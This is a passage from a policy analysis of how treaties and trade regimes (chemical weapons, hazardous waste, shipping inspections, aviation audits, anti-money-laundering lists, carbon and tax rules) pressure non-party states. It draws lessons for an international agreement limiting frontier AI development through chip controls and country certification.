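Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a non-party importing Schedule 3 chemicals must certify that they will be used only for permitted purposes and not re-exported, and it must name the end users. The ban on Schedule 2 exports exempts consumer goods packaged for retail sale and some products with low concentrations of the chemicals. But unlike the Montreal Protocol, the convention has no exemption for non-parties that follow its rules voluntarily. An AI agreement could grade chips similarly, banning sales of the most powerful ones to non-parties and requiring certificates for the rest.

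The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, only days after the United States became the 75th country to ratify it (Congressional Research Service, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Krepon attributes the Senate's approval mainly to the approaching deadline and the damage that staying out would have done to American standing (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Trade may also have helped. Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, pointed out that the chemical industry's main lobby group supported it, and that the group's members would face stricter export limits if the United States stayed out.

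The treaty also required little that the United States had not already decided to do, since it had given up making new chemical weapons. Even so, the Senate attached 28 conditions, one of which bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. A limit on frontier AI would require far more of the United States.

Angola became the 192nd party to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2015, The Trench reported. By August 2025 there were 193, according to the *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention. Israel signed in 1993 but has never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. South Sudan once told the OPCW's annual meeting that it had almost finished joining, according to Arab News.

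The OPCW has said that its rules on Schedule 3 exports promote universal membership. But the certificate those rules require is a fairly mild burden, and even the stricter bans have not persuaded the states with the strongest security reasons to stay out. Egypt has long tied its refusal to join to Israel's nuclear weapons, and North Korea doesn't answer the OPCW's letters.

### The Basel Convention and the United States

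The Basel Convention controls international shipments of hazardous waste, household waste and, since 2021, many kinds of plastic waste. Article 4(5) forbids parties to export these wastes to a non-party or import them from one (InforMEA, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*). But under Article 11 a party may make a separate agreement with a non-party if its terms are no less environmentally sound than the convention's.

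As of August 2024, the parties were 190 countries and the EU, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste*. It is hard to credit the trade ban with this growth, because poorer countries had a good reason to join anyway. If a party prohibits waste imports, the other parties must stop their companies from sending waste there.

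The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990, and the Senate approved it in 1992. But the EPA explains that the president can't ratify it until Congress passes a law to implement it. Yang and Fulton (2016) argue in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes* that the lack of such a law has been a bigger obstacle than Washington politics.

The United States hasn't ratified the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, but it trades with parties through side agreements. An OECD agreement lets it exchange waste for recycling and other forms of recovery with 36 other countries, including Japan and most of Europe. It has separate agreements with Canada and Mexico, and it can accept waste from Malaysia, the Philippines and Costa Rica but can't send waste to them. An American recycling company that can already trade with all these countries has little reason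 to lobby for ratification. Congress could remove the legal obstacle to ratification with an ordinary law, but it hasn't done so in more than 30 years, which suggests that the pressure is weak. Staying out still restricts some trade, because parties without such an agreement can't trade controlled plastic waste with the United States, according to the EPA.

Side agreements can also weaken the rules. In late 2020 the United States and Canada agreed to let some plastic waste cross their border without the advance notice and consent that the convention normally requires. Recycling Today reported that the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, argues that Article 11 agreements must offer equivalent protection and can't allow free trade in controlled waste. The arrangement with Canada looks doubtful by that standard. But parties only have to notify the convention's secretariat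 of their side agreements, not get them approved.

de Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, considers this lack of control a weakness. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, once had a similar problem. Wildlife traders were sending goods through non-parties to make them look legal, so the parties stopped accepting permits from any non-party that had not given the secretariat details of its authorities and scientific institutions.

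Suppose Castrel, the hypothetical country with its own frontier developers, stays out of an AI agreement but offers each party a private deal in which it buys chips and promises "equivalent" safety. Under a rule like Basel's, Castrel and one willing seller could decide between themselves that Castrel's standards were good enough. A rule like the Montreal Protocol's would require Castrel to supply data first, and all the parties would then have to decide together.

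### Does world trade law allow these bans?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must normally treat each other's goods equally and may not ban imports or exports, so a treaty's ban on trade with a non-party that belongs to the WTO needs an exception. De Anzizu thinks WTO rules can allow such bans if they match the restrictions the parties apply to each other. No government has challenged Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol at the WTO, so no panel has ruled on it.

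Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, allows exceptions for measures that are necessary to protect human life or that conserve natural resources, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles in essentially the same way as the United States. The United States then accepted different methods that worked equally well and made a serious effort to negotiate, and the Appellate Body ruled in its favor in 2001. A coalition on AI would likewise have a stronger legal case if it judged Castrel by what it built rather than by whether it had joined. The coalition would also need evidence that frontier AI threatened human life, a claim the current US government would dispute.

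The security exception, in Article XXI, covers trade in nuclear materials and military supplies, and action taken in a war or "other emergency in international relations". It also covers duties under the UN Charter, so a Security Council resolution would settle the matter. Without one, the coalition might argue that AI chips supply armed forces or that uncontrolled AI development is an emergency. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that political or economic differences alone are not an emergency. The United States maintains that each government can judge its own security needs. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

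Cloud computing and AI services come under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Members must generally treat suppliers from different foreign countries alike, but they need to open their markets only in the sectors they have listed. The GATS has its own exceptions for security, public order and human life, which can cover services sold over the internet, as a case about American restrictions on online gambling showed in 2005. The United States lost part of that case because its law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A coalition that blocked Castrel's chatbots while its own companies sold equally powerful ones would have the same problem. WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded file, such as an AI model, is a good or a service.

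### Would a ban on trade with non-parties work for AI?

The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. Customs officers could inspect a tank of CFCs or a refrigerator, few companies made the chemicals, users could switch to substitutes, and poorer countries had help with the cost. AI chips share most of these advantages, but downloadable models share very few.

| | Visible to authorities? | Few suppliers? | Good substitutes? | Could aid attract poorer countries? |
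|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, but easy to smuggle | Yes | Only for smaller models | Yes, with computing time |
| Cloud access | Only in the provider's records | Fairly few large ones | Approved providers | Yes, with subsidised access |
| AI services | The seller is, the model behind an app may not be | Few at the frontier | Services from permitted models | Yes, with free access |
| Downloadable models | Hardly at all | No, anyone with a copy can share it | Models already released | Less, because copies are often free |

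In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher estimates that about three factories make the main component of almost all AI chips, so inspectors could watch every chip that left. Some chips would still be smuggled, as CFCs were in the 1990s, when smuggling became serious enough for the parties to the Montreal Protocol to require licences for imports and exports.

The incentive to smuggle chips, or to stay out of an agreement altogether, is also much greater than it was for CFCs. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with NVIDIA's market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. This exaggerates the gap because it compares an industry's sales with a company's share value. Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry was.

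A ban on selling chips to Avela, the hypothetical country with cheap electricity but no AI industry, would achieve little if a company there could rent the same chips over the internet. The parties would therefore have to treat renting as an export. Cloud companies in the parties' countries could enforce this fairly well, because they bill their customers and can see how many chips each one uses. The parties would not have this control over data centres in Castrel.

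AI services resemble circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, because a chatbot's answer doesn't show how much computation went into training the model. The coalition could still ban the services of particular companies, since frontier developers are well known. Such a ban would take customers away from Castrel's developers, a loss that South Korea's electronics companies also feared. But a small software company could build Castrel's model into its own product without disclosing it, and determined users could hide their location to reach the model directly.

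Trade bans are least useful against downloadable models. A country that used CFCs needed new supplies every year, whereas one copy of a model is enough for a whole country. The coalition could forbid its banks and hospitals to use Castrel's models, but developers who give those models away would lose little revenue.

Substitutes are a problem for all four. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, but a government that wants the most capable AI won't be satisfied with a weaker model. Avela might accept one if it mainly wants better medical diagnosis and help for its schools. Permitted models could meet much of that need, and a fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for access and inspections.

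Copying the ten-year grace period would be far riskier. China could double its use of CFCs during that period without ruining the treaty, because the ozone layer could recover later. Finke estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, so a trailing country with even one extra year to train models above the cap could overtake the countries that had stopped.

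## How do shipping, aviation and finance rules reach states that have not accepted them?

Governments can set conditions for using their ports, airports and banks, and foreign companies have to meet them even if their own country has rejected the rules behind them. A ship registered in a non-party state may still need to unload in Rotterdam, and a bank in Karachi still needs a partner bank in New York to send dollars. This pressure is strong when the countries setting the conditions control something everyone else needs. With AI, the country that most openly rejects international control also supplies much of what other countries would have to refuse in order to apply the same pressure.

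### Port inspections

Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and is supposed to make sure it meets international rules. Some flag states do this badly, and others haven't joined the treaties, so the country where a ship docks can inspect it too. This is called port State control. IMO's *Port State Control* calls these inspections a "second line of defence" against substandard ships.

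Shipping rules reach non-parties through a principle called "no more favourable treatment". A port inspector must not treat a ship from a non-party better than a ship from a party. Ship Inspection's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?* gives the example of the IMO's rules on air pollution from ships. Ships from the many states that have not ratified these rules must still meet them to pass inspection. The principle works only in the ports of states that are parties.

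An inspection starts with the ship's certificates. If the inspector has clear grounds to think the ship doesn't match them, or the crew doesn't know essential procedures, the inspector examines the ship in more detail. A ship with serious faults can't leave until the owner has corrected them, except to sail to the nearest suitable repair yard. The port state reports the detention to the IMO, and other ports may single out the ship for inspection. Under the agreement that covers most of coastal Europe and Canada, ports can also ban a ship after repeated detentions (Paris MoU, *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*).

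Nine regional agreements coordinate the inspections, and the United States runs its own system. The table's 2025 figures come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* and the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026).

| Inspection system | Inspections | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|
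| Paris MoU (Europe and Canada) | 16,474 | 4.18% |
| Tokyo MOU (Asia-Pacific) | 35,546 | 3.53% |
| US Coast Guard | 8,999 | 0.85% |

In the Black Sea the rate was 9.07%, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. A low rate could mean good ships or lenient inspections, so these rates don't show which region has the best inspectors.

The Paris MoU also publishes white, grey and black lists of flag states. The lists use three years of results and include every flag with at least 30 inspections (Paris MoU, 2026). Inspectors detained Norwegian ships in 23 of 1,742 inspections, or 1.3%, which put Norway near the top of the white list. They detained Cameroonian ships in 44 of 138 inspections, or 32%, the worst on the black list. A flag's record affects the risk rating of every ship that uses it, so even a careful owner has a reason to complain to the flag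 state's government or register elsewhere.

Rival governments can work together on ship inspections. China, Russia, Japan, Australia and Canada all belong to the Tokyo MOU, whose shared database is in Moscow. Chinese inspectors carried out more than a quarter of its inspections in 2025. But the Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

A government can also use inspections to pressure another country. In January 2026 a Panamanian court struck down a Hong Kong company's contract to run two ports at the Panama Canal. The Jordan Times' *US accuses China of detaining Panama-flagged ships* reports that Chinese ports then detained far more Panamanian-flagged ships than usual, and that the US Federal Maritime Commission accused China of trying to punish Panama. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reports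 that China denied targeting Panama and blamed incidents between the ships and fishing vessels.

In July the IMO Council heard a complaint that Panamanian ships made up more than half of one month's detentions in the region, although the Tokyo MOU rates Panama as a low-risk flag (text in InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session*, 2026). The surge has since ended, but many owners had already moved their ships to other flags. A government considering an AI agreement would have good reason to ask what would stop a rival from failing its companies in inspections over an unrelated dispute.

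Port inspectors also can't reach ships that avoid their ports. The "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers that carries Russian oil often passes through European waters without stopping. These tankers make few port calls outside their trade route, so they face little pressure to meet the rules, according to The Maritime Executive's *Sanctions Have Not Slowed the Growth of the Shadow Fleet*. When Panama began to remove such ships from its register, hundreds moved to flags with worse records. Many others joined Russia's own register in late 2025 and early 2026, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*. Marine Link's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that a growing number of ships sail with fraudulent registrations and certificates.

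AI companies in Castrel, the hypothetical country with its own frontier developers, could likewise sell only at home and in other countries outside the agreement. They would lose customers, but their models could be just as dangerous to everyone else.

### Safety audits in aviation

Aviation rules mainly target national regulators. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground a plane, so other governments decide how to respond to a bad result. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards. If the country fails, the agency can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Even a careful airline can therefore lose its American routes because its home regulator is weak,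 so it has a strong reason to lobby for better oversight.

China recognises a foreign crew licence only if the country that issued it applies standards at least as strict as ICAO's minimum, and the EU has a similar rule. This limits the value of ICAO's opt-out, because pilots from a country that uses it may be unable to fly to China.

Countries that fall short can also get help. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained people there until the country resolved it.

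Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement, so it is weak evidence that the audits work. ICAO also has 193 member states, so aviation has almost no true holdouts. The audits mostly pressure members with poor regulators, which is easier than winning over a government that rejects the rules.

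### CORSIA and its route rule

CORSIA, ICAO's carbon scheme for international flights, requires airlines to buy carbon credits for a route only if the countries at both ends take part, as GreenAir News explains. The requirement applies when the sector's emissions rise above a baseline, which Climate Focus (2026) gives as 85% of the 2019 level for the years 2024 to 2035.

Suppose Germany takes part in the aviation offsetting scheme and Castrel doesn't. No airline then has to offset its emissions on flights between the two countries. Their airlines compete on equal terms, but Castrel's refusal also exempts German airlines on that route. A rule like the one ports apply to visiting ships would cover every flight that landed in Germany.

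The difference grows quickly as more countries stay out. Suppose there are ten countries with one route between each pair, which makes 45 routes.

| Countries that stay out | Routes covered if both ends must take part | Routes covered if one end is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 36 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 42 |
| 5 | 10 | 35 |

When three countries stay out, CORSIA's rule covers less than half of the routes, while the port-style rule covers 93%. A government may still prefer CORSIA's rule because it avoids disputes with holdouts like the one over the EU's carbon charge on foreign airlines.

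CORSIA started with 88 participating states in 2021 and had 130 in 2026, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026). The total rises to 134 in January 2027, when the voluntary period ends. Participation will then be mandatory for every state that had more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, along with the largest states that together made up 90% of it, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026). The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

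*The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem* (Aslam, 2026) reports that the four additional states include China, India and Brazil, which will enter the aviation emissions scheme for the first time. China was on early lists of volunteers but dropped off before the scheme began, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *China no longer participating in start of aviation emissions deal*. In April, Taipei Times (2026) still doubted whether the next phase would really be mandatory. A government with strong objections could also use ICAO's opt-out.

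The route rule would be a poor model for an AI agreement. If limits on cloud computing applied only when both the seller's and the buyer's countries had joined, a company in a member state could rent any number of chips to Castrel, which has not joined.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has about 40 members but influences nearly every country. It publishes 40 recommendations and assesses countries' laws and how well they work. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list if they have agreed to fix them, and the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, on a black list.

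The FATF cannot fine a bank or a government, but its lists still affect listed countries because their banks usually need accounts at foreign banks to make international payments. Regulators in New York or London expect banks there to check business from high-risk countries more closely. These checks cost money, and some banks prefer to drop customers from those countries. Pakistan, which is not an FATF member, was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and was removed after completing a 34-point reform programme.

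Studies disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates, from data on 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The study used machine learning to choose which other differences between countries to control for, but countries are often listed when investors already have other reasons to leave, so the estimate may include some losses that listing did not cause.

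Grey-listing seems to have a smaller effect on payments. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before, and it found little sign of an effect on trade.

In *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, Kudrle (2009) looked for breaks in banking flows after international bodies blacklisted a group of tax havens, but found no large or consistent change across the group. Customers who choose a country for its secrecy may not mind its bad reputation.

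FATF listing may change a country's laws even where it has little effect on money flows. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to outlaw terrorist financing in the way the FATF wanted. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But they acknowledge that money laundering is hard to measure, so it is hard to tell whether the new laws reduced it. An AI body could run into the same problem if governments passed the laws it asked for but rarely inspected data centres.

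### A certificate for countries

Trager and colleagues propose applying these methods to AI through an International AI Organization, which would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose regulations met them, an approach called jurisdictional certification. The organisation would assess each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, while national regulators would oversee the companies. A country that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead.

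Certified countries would refuse imports if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Countries would impose these restrictions under their national laws, and the organisation would impose no penalties.

The standards could require a licence to train or release any model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Large developers and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need licences, and the data centres could not rent computing power to anyone unlicensed. The MIRI draft would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas this system would allow it if the regulator approved. The system would limit development only if the standards required regulators to refuse licences.

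One option is to make enforcement a condition of the certificate. Suppose Borvia, the hypothetical chip-making country, has a certificate and wants to resume sales to Castrel. Under this condition, Borvia would lose its certificate and its access to certified markets if it sold the chips, so it would have less reason to leave other countries to bear the cost of punishing Castrel. This partly answers Barrett and Dannenberg's worry that countries won't impose penalties that hurt themselves. But Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a chain, because each remaining member would have to cut off trade with a larger group of countries.

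The proposal leaves out military and intelligence AI, which the researchers expect to take longer to regulate. That is a large gap, since Castrel could label a training run as military and keep its certificate. The line between military and civilian AI is also getting harder to draw. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, describes how armed forces have started to use commercial cloud services. In June 2026, attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military operations.

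### Can anyone trace the AI in a product?

An inspector can see that a ship is missing a lifeboat, but can rarely tell from a finished product which AI helped to make it. Suppose a carmaker in a certified country sells a car whose braking software an engineer wrote with help from Castrel's chatbot. Nothing in the car would reveal this, and if the engineer had used a downloaded copy of the model, Castrel's developer might not know either.

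Trager and colleagues point to the timber trade, where certified and uncertified planks can look identical. The Forest Stewardship Council therefore audits every company that handles the wood, so that buyers can rely on the records. Trager and colleagues also mention techniques for marking digital files to show their origin. Large companies could probably keep similar records for the AI models built into their products, and auditors could compare these with bills from cloud providers.

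Records of every tool that every employee used would be far less reliable. They would also cover so much that a strict import ban could stop most trade in software. A coalition would do better to start with direct sales of AI services and products that run an identifiable model. This would let through the car with the chatbot's code but still take a lot of revenue from Castrel's developers.

A narrower ban would also be easier to defend at the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues expect trade restrictions based on agreed international standards to have a good chance of being upheld there, but a panel would still ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

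### Who audits the auditors?

In the timber system, more than 40 organisations certify companies, and a separate body checks the certifiers. Shipping has a similar arrangement. Many flag states let private organisations survey their ships and issue certificates, and the Paris MoU rates those organisations by how often inspectors later detain the ships they approved. The IMO also audits its member states under a framework it renewed in December (IMO, 2025).

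An AI organisation would find it harder to check a certificate afterwards. Trager and colleagues would keep international staff away from the most advanced companies so that they can't learn trade secrets and pass them on. Castrel's regulator would therefore inspect Castrel's developers, and foreigners would mostly see the regulator's reports. Shipping used to rely on flag states in much the same way, and port inspections exist because some flag states didn't check their ships properly.

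Importing countries could test Castrel's models before letting companies sell them, much as port officials inspect ships. Tests would reveal something about what a model does, but not how much compute went into it or whether the developer had a more dangerous model that it wasn't selling. Those facts matter most for a limit on development. Certification would therefore need inspectors or monitoring hardware in the leading countries' data centres, which is the access those countries would be least willing to give.

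Governments would also fight over who controlled the organisation. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, whose board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would let them help decide whether their own regulators had passed. A country could also run its own checks, as the United States does in aviation, though this would make the international certificate less valuable.

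### What if the largest supplier has no certificate?

Port bans work on small flag states because their ships need the ports of richer countries. Cameroon can't hurt Europe much by closing its ports to European ships. If the uncertified country were the United States, members would have to give up many of the best AI services, and American companies design most of the chips that members would threaten to withhold.

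The 2025 count of notable AI models gives a rough idea of the loss. Members would be left with 12% of the new models if neither the United States nor China were certified, and 45% if only China were. Many governments, such as those of Japan and Australia, would be reluctant to adopt a certificate that made them so dependent on Chinese models.

Members would still have some bargaining power, because American AI companies want foreign customers. But the import ban would hurt members immediately, while the American companies could rely on their domestic market for some time. Trager and colleagues say certification would be extremely desirable if most large markets required it. That is probably right, but most large markets would have to join first.

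### Rules for the largest systems only

Stauffacher bases a more modest proposal on banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan for their own collapse. Most other banking rules stayed national. Stauffacher would likewise limit binding international AI rules to loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm.

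The rules would cover models that were trained with more compute than a set threshold, between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and that showed capabilities well beyond earlier systems. Regulators choose the most important banks in a similar way, by combining measures such as size with judgement about how hard a bank would be to replace. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would review the threshold regularly. Below the threshold, countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports and keep full control over matters such as data and industrial policy.

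This threshold is at least 100 times higher than the one at which the MIRI draft bans training, so it would affect very few developers, and inspectors could easily find the data centres. As with any fixed threshold, developers could train more capable models below it as algorithms improved, so the Panel would have to keep lowering it.

Banking is a weaker precedent for binding rules, because the Basel Committee, which writes the standards for large banks, can't bind any country. Governments put its standards into their own law, and a foreign bank then has to satisfy the regulators wherever it wants to operate. Stauffacher wants the AI rules to be binding, which would require a treaty, and states that didn't join the treaty could still refuse the rules.

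To attract poorer countries, Stauffacher would combine the rules with shared regional computing centres, funding for models that anyone can use, and help adapting open models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar promise to share peaceful technology, and Stauffacher notes that many developing countries think the nuclear powers didn't keep it. Avela, the hypothetical country with cheap electricity and no AI industry, would have a good reason to join if the money came early. Castrel already has its own models and chips, so it would gain very little from the same offer.

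## What happens when the state that refuses is a major power?

A major power that refuses an international rule usually avoids it, at least in part. American threats have delayed a carbon price on shipping and won American companies an exemption from the global minimum tax. The United States, China and others made the EU give up charging foreign airlines for flights to and from Europe. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nuclear suppliers made an exception for it in 2008. The Mine Ban Treaty worked well for 25 years without the largest military powers, but five countries that border Russia have now left.

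### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

The International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework would charge ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide, for using dirty fuel (IMO, 2025). Each ship would have two targets for cutting the greenhouse gases it emits per unit of energy. The easier target is a 4% cut in 2028 and 30% in 2035, and the harder one is 17% and 43%. According to Gabbatiss's *Q&A* (2025), ships would pay $380 a tonne for emissions beyond the easier target and $100 a tonne for those between the two. Researchers at University College London expected this to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries.

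In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted against. The United States had walked out halfway through the meeting, but its absence made little difference at the time because it isn't one of the biggest shipping nations. Still, it couldn't ignore the rule, since foreign ports would have applied it to American ships and American importers would have paid part of the cost.

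In August, the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* carried a warning from four members of Trump's cabinet to other IMO members that Washington would "not hesitate to retaliate". Shortly before the October vote, the administration publicly threatened supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, reports nine diplomats' accounts of private threats. One Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore in American ports. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, by Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues (2025), reports similar accounts from European officials, including threats to the visas of negotiators' families. The administration denies making personal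 threats but openly says it derailed the deal. The framework's supporters could offer poorer countries money from the fund, but they had no comparable threat to make.

On 17 October 2025 the committee voted to adjourn for a year, by 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* (2025) lists the countries that had changed position since April. China and India voted for the delay, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained. American pressure probably doesn't explain all of these shifts. China is hard to intimidate with visa bans, and a State Department official told Friedman and colleagues that some countries already had reservations.

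The framework recovered some support in 2026. In March the United States asked the IMO to stop considering it, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). But at the spring meeting, 59 countries backed it as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Five countries had switched back to supporting it, and ten had moved from abstaining to supporting it.

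That was still only 54% of the countries that took a side, and adopting the rule takes two-thirds. Even after adoption, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn the vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Washington's partners in the spring included Liberia and Panama, according to Schuler (2026) in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*. Those two countries have some of the largest ship registers in the world.

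By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported some form of central pricing (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026)). But when the committee met again in December, it agreed on the outline of a new text instead of voting on the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the new text as weaker. The outline starts with one set of targets instead of two and doesn't specify how strict they will be. Shipowners could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects and keeping the returns, so a company might make money by missing its target.

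The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than first planned. Negotiators will work from the new text at the next talks, in April 2027 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to implement. The concessions haven't yet persuaded the United States, which still rejects any mandatory carbon price and proposes a voluntary reward scheme (The Straits Times, *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*).

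### The EU's carbon charge on foreign airlines

From January 2012 the EU required every airline that used its airports to hand over permits for the carbon dioxide emitted over the whole of each flight. A flight from Beijing to Frankfurt needed permits for its emissions over Siberia as well as over Germany. Airlines got most of the permits free, and the European Commission expected the scheme to add at most about €12 to a long-haul ticket. An airline that didn't comply faced a fine of €100 for each missing tonne and, eventually, a ban from European airports.

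The United States, China, India and Russia all objected, mainly because the EU was charging for emissions outside its own airspace. American airlines took the case to the European Court of Justice and lost in December 2011.

China then forbade its airlines to take part without government permission. It also held up Airbus orders worth about $12 billion, according to Airbus's parent company. In February 2012 more than 20 countries met in Moscow and drew up a list of countermeasures, which included extra charges on European airlines and limits on new routes. In September the US Senate voted to let the government forbid American airlines to comply. The pressure divided the Europeans. Airbus and several large European airlines wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain to warn them of the damage.

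In November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe, officially to give ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a year to agree on a global scheme. ICAO took until 2016 to produce CORSIA, and the EU extended the suspension several times while it waited. European resistance helped produce a global scheme, but a much weaker one. Gabbatiss notes that the shipping framework's $380 price was about 20 times what CORSIA credits cost in April 2025.

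The EU still charges foreign airlines for flights between European airports. Its 2023 law exempts most other international flights until the end of 2026 and provides for a proposal to charge for departing flights from 2027 if CORSIA proves too weak.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. Under the agreement, a country that stayed out would give up revenue without protecting its companies. Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at only 5%. It pays $5 million there, $10 million less than the minimum (leaving aside a deduction for real economic activity). The company's home country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the "undertaxed profits rule" lets other members where the company has staff and buildings collect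 it instead. If Germany had 60% of those staff and buildings, it would get $6 million.

The Biden administration supported the agreement, but Congress never passed a law to carry it out. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared that it had no force in the United States.

By then Britain and most EU members had enacted the undertaxed profits rule. Republicans in the House of Representatives responded with Section 899 of their tax bill, which would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries with such a rule by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points. The increase threatened European pension funds and manufacturers that had no part in the original dispute.

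The G7 governments gave way in June 2025, before the bill became law, and agreed to exempt American multinationals from both the home-country rule and the undertaxed profits rule because the United States had minimum taxes of its own. Congress then dropped Section 899. In January 2026 the wider group of almost 150 countries accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement, which applies to financial years from the start of 2026. The group plans to review it by 2029.

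The low-tax country in the example can still collect the missing $10 million, but Germany can no longer collect any of it. A tax haven that hosts mainly American companies also has less reason to raise its rate now, because other members can't collect the tax it forgoes. The minimum tax still applies to companies from other countries, and members can charge American companies the full 15% on profits earned in the members' own territory.

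### India and nuclear supply

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may have such weapons. The other parties promise not to acquire them, accept inspections and can trade in civilian nuclear technology. India refused to join on those terms. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

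Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A 1978 American law stopped nuclear exports to countries that did not allow inspections of all their nuclear sites, and in 1992 the group adopted the same condition. When India tested more weapons in 1998, the United States and Japan added economic sanctions.

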